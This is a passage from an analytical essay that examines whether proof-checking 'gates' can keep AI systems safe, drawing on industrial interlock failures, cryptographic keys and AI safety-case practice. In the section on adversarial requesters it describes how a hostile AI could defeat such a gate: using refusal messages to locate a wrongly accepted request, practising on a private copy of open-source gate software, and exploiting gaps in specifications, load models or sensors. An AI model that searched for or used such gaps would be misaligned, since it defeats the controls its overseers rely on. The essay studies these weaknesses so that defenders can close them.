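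The fourth premise is plausible for a single gate with well-maintained hardware. But thousands of gates would probably run the same checker, and a flaw in it could open all of them at once. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using independent checkers to reduce the dependence on one program. That should help, though perhaps less than multiplying the checkers' failure rates would suggest, because independently written programs can share faults.

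### 5. People leave the gate in place

German safety experts estimated that people had defeated safeguards on about 27 per cent of machines, mostly because the safeguards got in the way. A proof gate could get in the way more than a guard does, because it refuses every dangerous request and also any safe request for which the AI cannot find a proof in time. No general method can decide every statement that such a gate might require the AI to prove.

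Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 safe requests a day and the gate wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them. Staff could avoid those ten refusals a day by bypassing the gate. Competition adds to the pressure to do so, because a company without a gate could work faster.

The reply is that better AI makes the gate less of an obstacle, because a more capable prover finds more proofs sooner while the standard for accepting a proof stays the same. The Airlock also returns the reason for each refusal, so the agent can correct its proof or choose another action. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusable contract templates, which would reduce many proofs to simple arithmetic. They want evaluations to count completed tasks as well as violations, so that a gate that refuses everything is not rated a success.

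Tamper-resistant hardware is another possible answer. Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed sensors that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them. Such hardware would make a gate harder to defeat, but it would not remove the reason for defeating it. A company that owns the equipment could also buy a machine with no gate, or persuade its government to allow exemptions.

Industrial experience therefore supports the fifth premise only for gates that rarely interrupt legitimate work. A gate on a synthesiser might meet that condition if it approved routine orders within seconds. A gate on general AI would obstruct more work, and removing it would bring a much larger commercial advantage. No study has yet measured how often users would try to bypass a proof gate.

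### 6. The gate withstands a requester that searches for its errors

This premise has the least industrial evidence behind it. Failures such as seized valves and worn brakes don't involve anyone looking for weaknesses in an interlock. The Triton attackers did look for them, but were discovered because of their own mistakes.

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts one dangerous request in a million. As a PFDavg, 10⁻⁶ would be ten times better than the strictest figure in the SIL 4 band. But if an AI makes 10 million independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

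1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.99995.

On average, ten attempts would succeed. At 100 requests a second, all 10 million would take about 28 hours. The AI would have an even chance of at least one success after about 690,000 attempts, which would take just under two hours.

Deliberate search can be far quicker. Suppose each request has 20 yes-or-no features, giving about a million combinations, and the gate wrongly accepts exactly one. Trying combinations one by one would take about half a million attempts on average. But if the gate's replies show whether each feature matches the wrongly accepted combination, the AI can work out the features one at a time in about 20 attempts. Error messages that help an honest agent correct its request can therefore also help a hostile agent find the gate's flaw.

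Engineers could lock the gate after a few refusals, though this would also block some honest users. Locking does not help if the AI can practise on its own copy of the gate. Anyone can inspect the Airlock's software, and Wang and colleagues assume that the AI has the full source code of their system. An AI could then search in private for a request that the gate wrongly accepts, and submit only that one.

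#### What a sound checker changes

Proponents of proof-gated AI have a strong answer for errors of reasoning. A gate that estimates whether a request looks dangerous will sometimes be wrong, and even an error rate of one in a million is likely to let something through in ten million attempts. A sound proof checker accepts no false conclusions as long as its program and hardware work correctly, so repeated attempts don't help.

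A hostile AI would then look for requests that really do satisfy the specification but are still dangerous. In a robot cell, it might find three kinds of error:

- The specification limits the arm's speed near people but does not mention thrown objects. The robot opens its gripper in mid-swing and throws a metal part.
- The model assumes a load of 5 kg. The arm is carrying 20 kg, so it takes longer to stop than the proof predicts.
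- The floor scanner cannot detect a person standing on a platform. The proof uses its reading that the area is empty.

In each case the proof is valid and the checker worked correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to get the most out of a contract will exploit differences between the contract's wording and what the parties wanted. For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match.

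Appointing an expert can also bring back the error rate that the proof checker removed. The Airlock records each rating, so an agent cannot keep asking the same question until it gets a good rating. But the agent could rewrite the hotel's description to make a good rating more likely. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing experts on misleading examples and restricting the evidence they receive.

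#### Keys and rules

Wang and colleagues calculate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years, even if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor. This is a good reason to expect that an AI could not forge a signature on a new set of rules, provided that the keys stay secret and the mathematics behind them is sound.

The calculation works because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right key. Safety rules lack this protection because their gaps follow patterns that an intelligent reader can find. Cryptography can stop an AI from changing the rules but not from exploiting badly written ones. Wang and colleagues therefore have to assume that people can write adequate rules. They weaken this assumption by allowing updates, so the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks. But an update made after an accident is too late if the first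 accident is catastrophic.

#### Searching before the adversary does

Defenders can use AI to search for the same gaps before a gate enters service. Ciliberto and colleagues propose "formalizer" agents that draft contracts, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy their wording but not their purpose. Ammann wants tools that show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

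The defender still has the harder task, because a hostile AI needs only one missed gap in the specification. If there are ten gaps and the review has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is about 35 per cent. But a narrow machine may have few enough states that the defender can check them all, as in the railway junction. A robot cell may also face an AI that makes mistakes but is not hostile, in which case the ordinary failure rate is a reasonable guide.

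The sixth premise therefore holds for errors of reasoning, which is an advance on older safety controllers. It is plausible for specifications, models and sensors only where the machine is simple and its environment is well controlled. The premise remains unproven for general AI, and a low failure rate in ordinary tests would be weak evidence for it.

### 7. Outsiders can trust the gate's certificate

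Buyers who rely on a safety controller's certificate have to trust an assessor they have never met. In the Gujarat trial, auditors whom the polluting plants had chosen and paid often reported false readings. A formal proof largely avoids this problem for the gate's logic, because anyone with a proof checker can check it again and the result does not depend on who paid for the proof.

Outsiders still need to know that the proof applies to the machine in front of them. Ammann describes this as an unsolved problem for regulators and for companies that build on one another's components. The Airlock uses remote attestation, in which hardware identifies the software it is running so that both parties can check it before they sign. This could have exposed altered firmware, but it would not reveal a missing padlock or an extra wire, so somebody would still have to inspect the installation.

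AI companies are turning to safety cases for everything a proof does not cover. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in the nuclear industry and elsewhere have used them for decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI use the name but omit much of the method. Developers tend to test a finished model and then argue that it is safe to release. In aviation, the argument begins with design decisions and continues until the aircraft retires, and crash-free tests are only one part of it.

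Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is written to confirm a decision already made. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) accepts part of the criticism. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. It also calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, so that the safety argument is made during development.

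For a robot cell, a buyer could combine a proof of the logic with the certificates and site inspections that industry already uses. A synthesiser needs more, because it puts the public at risk rather than the buyer. The public would have to trust the list of prohibited sequences, part of which might be secret to avoid helping terrorists. For general AI, a published proof could give outsiders better evidence about the checker than any certificate. They would still need someone independent to judge whether the specification covers the dangers that matter, because the company that wrote it has a financial interest in the answer.
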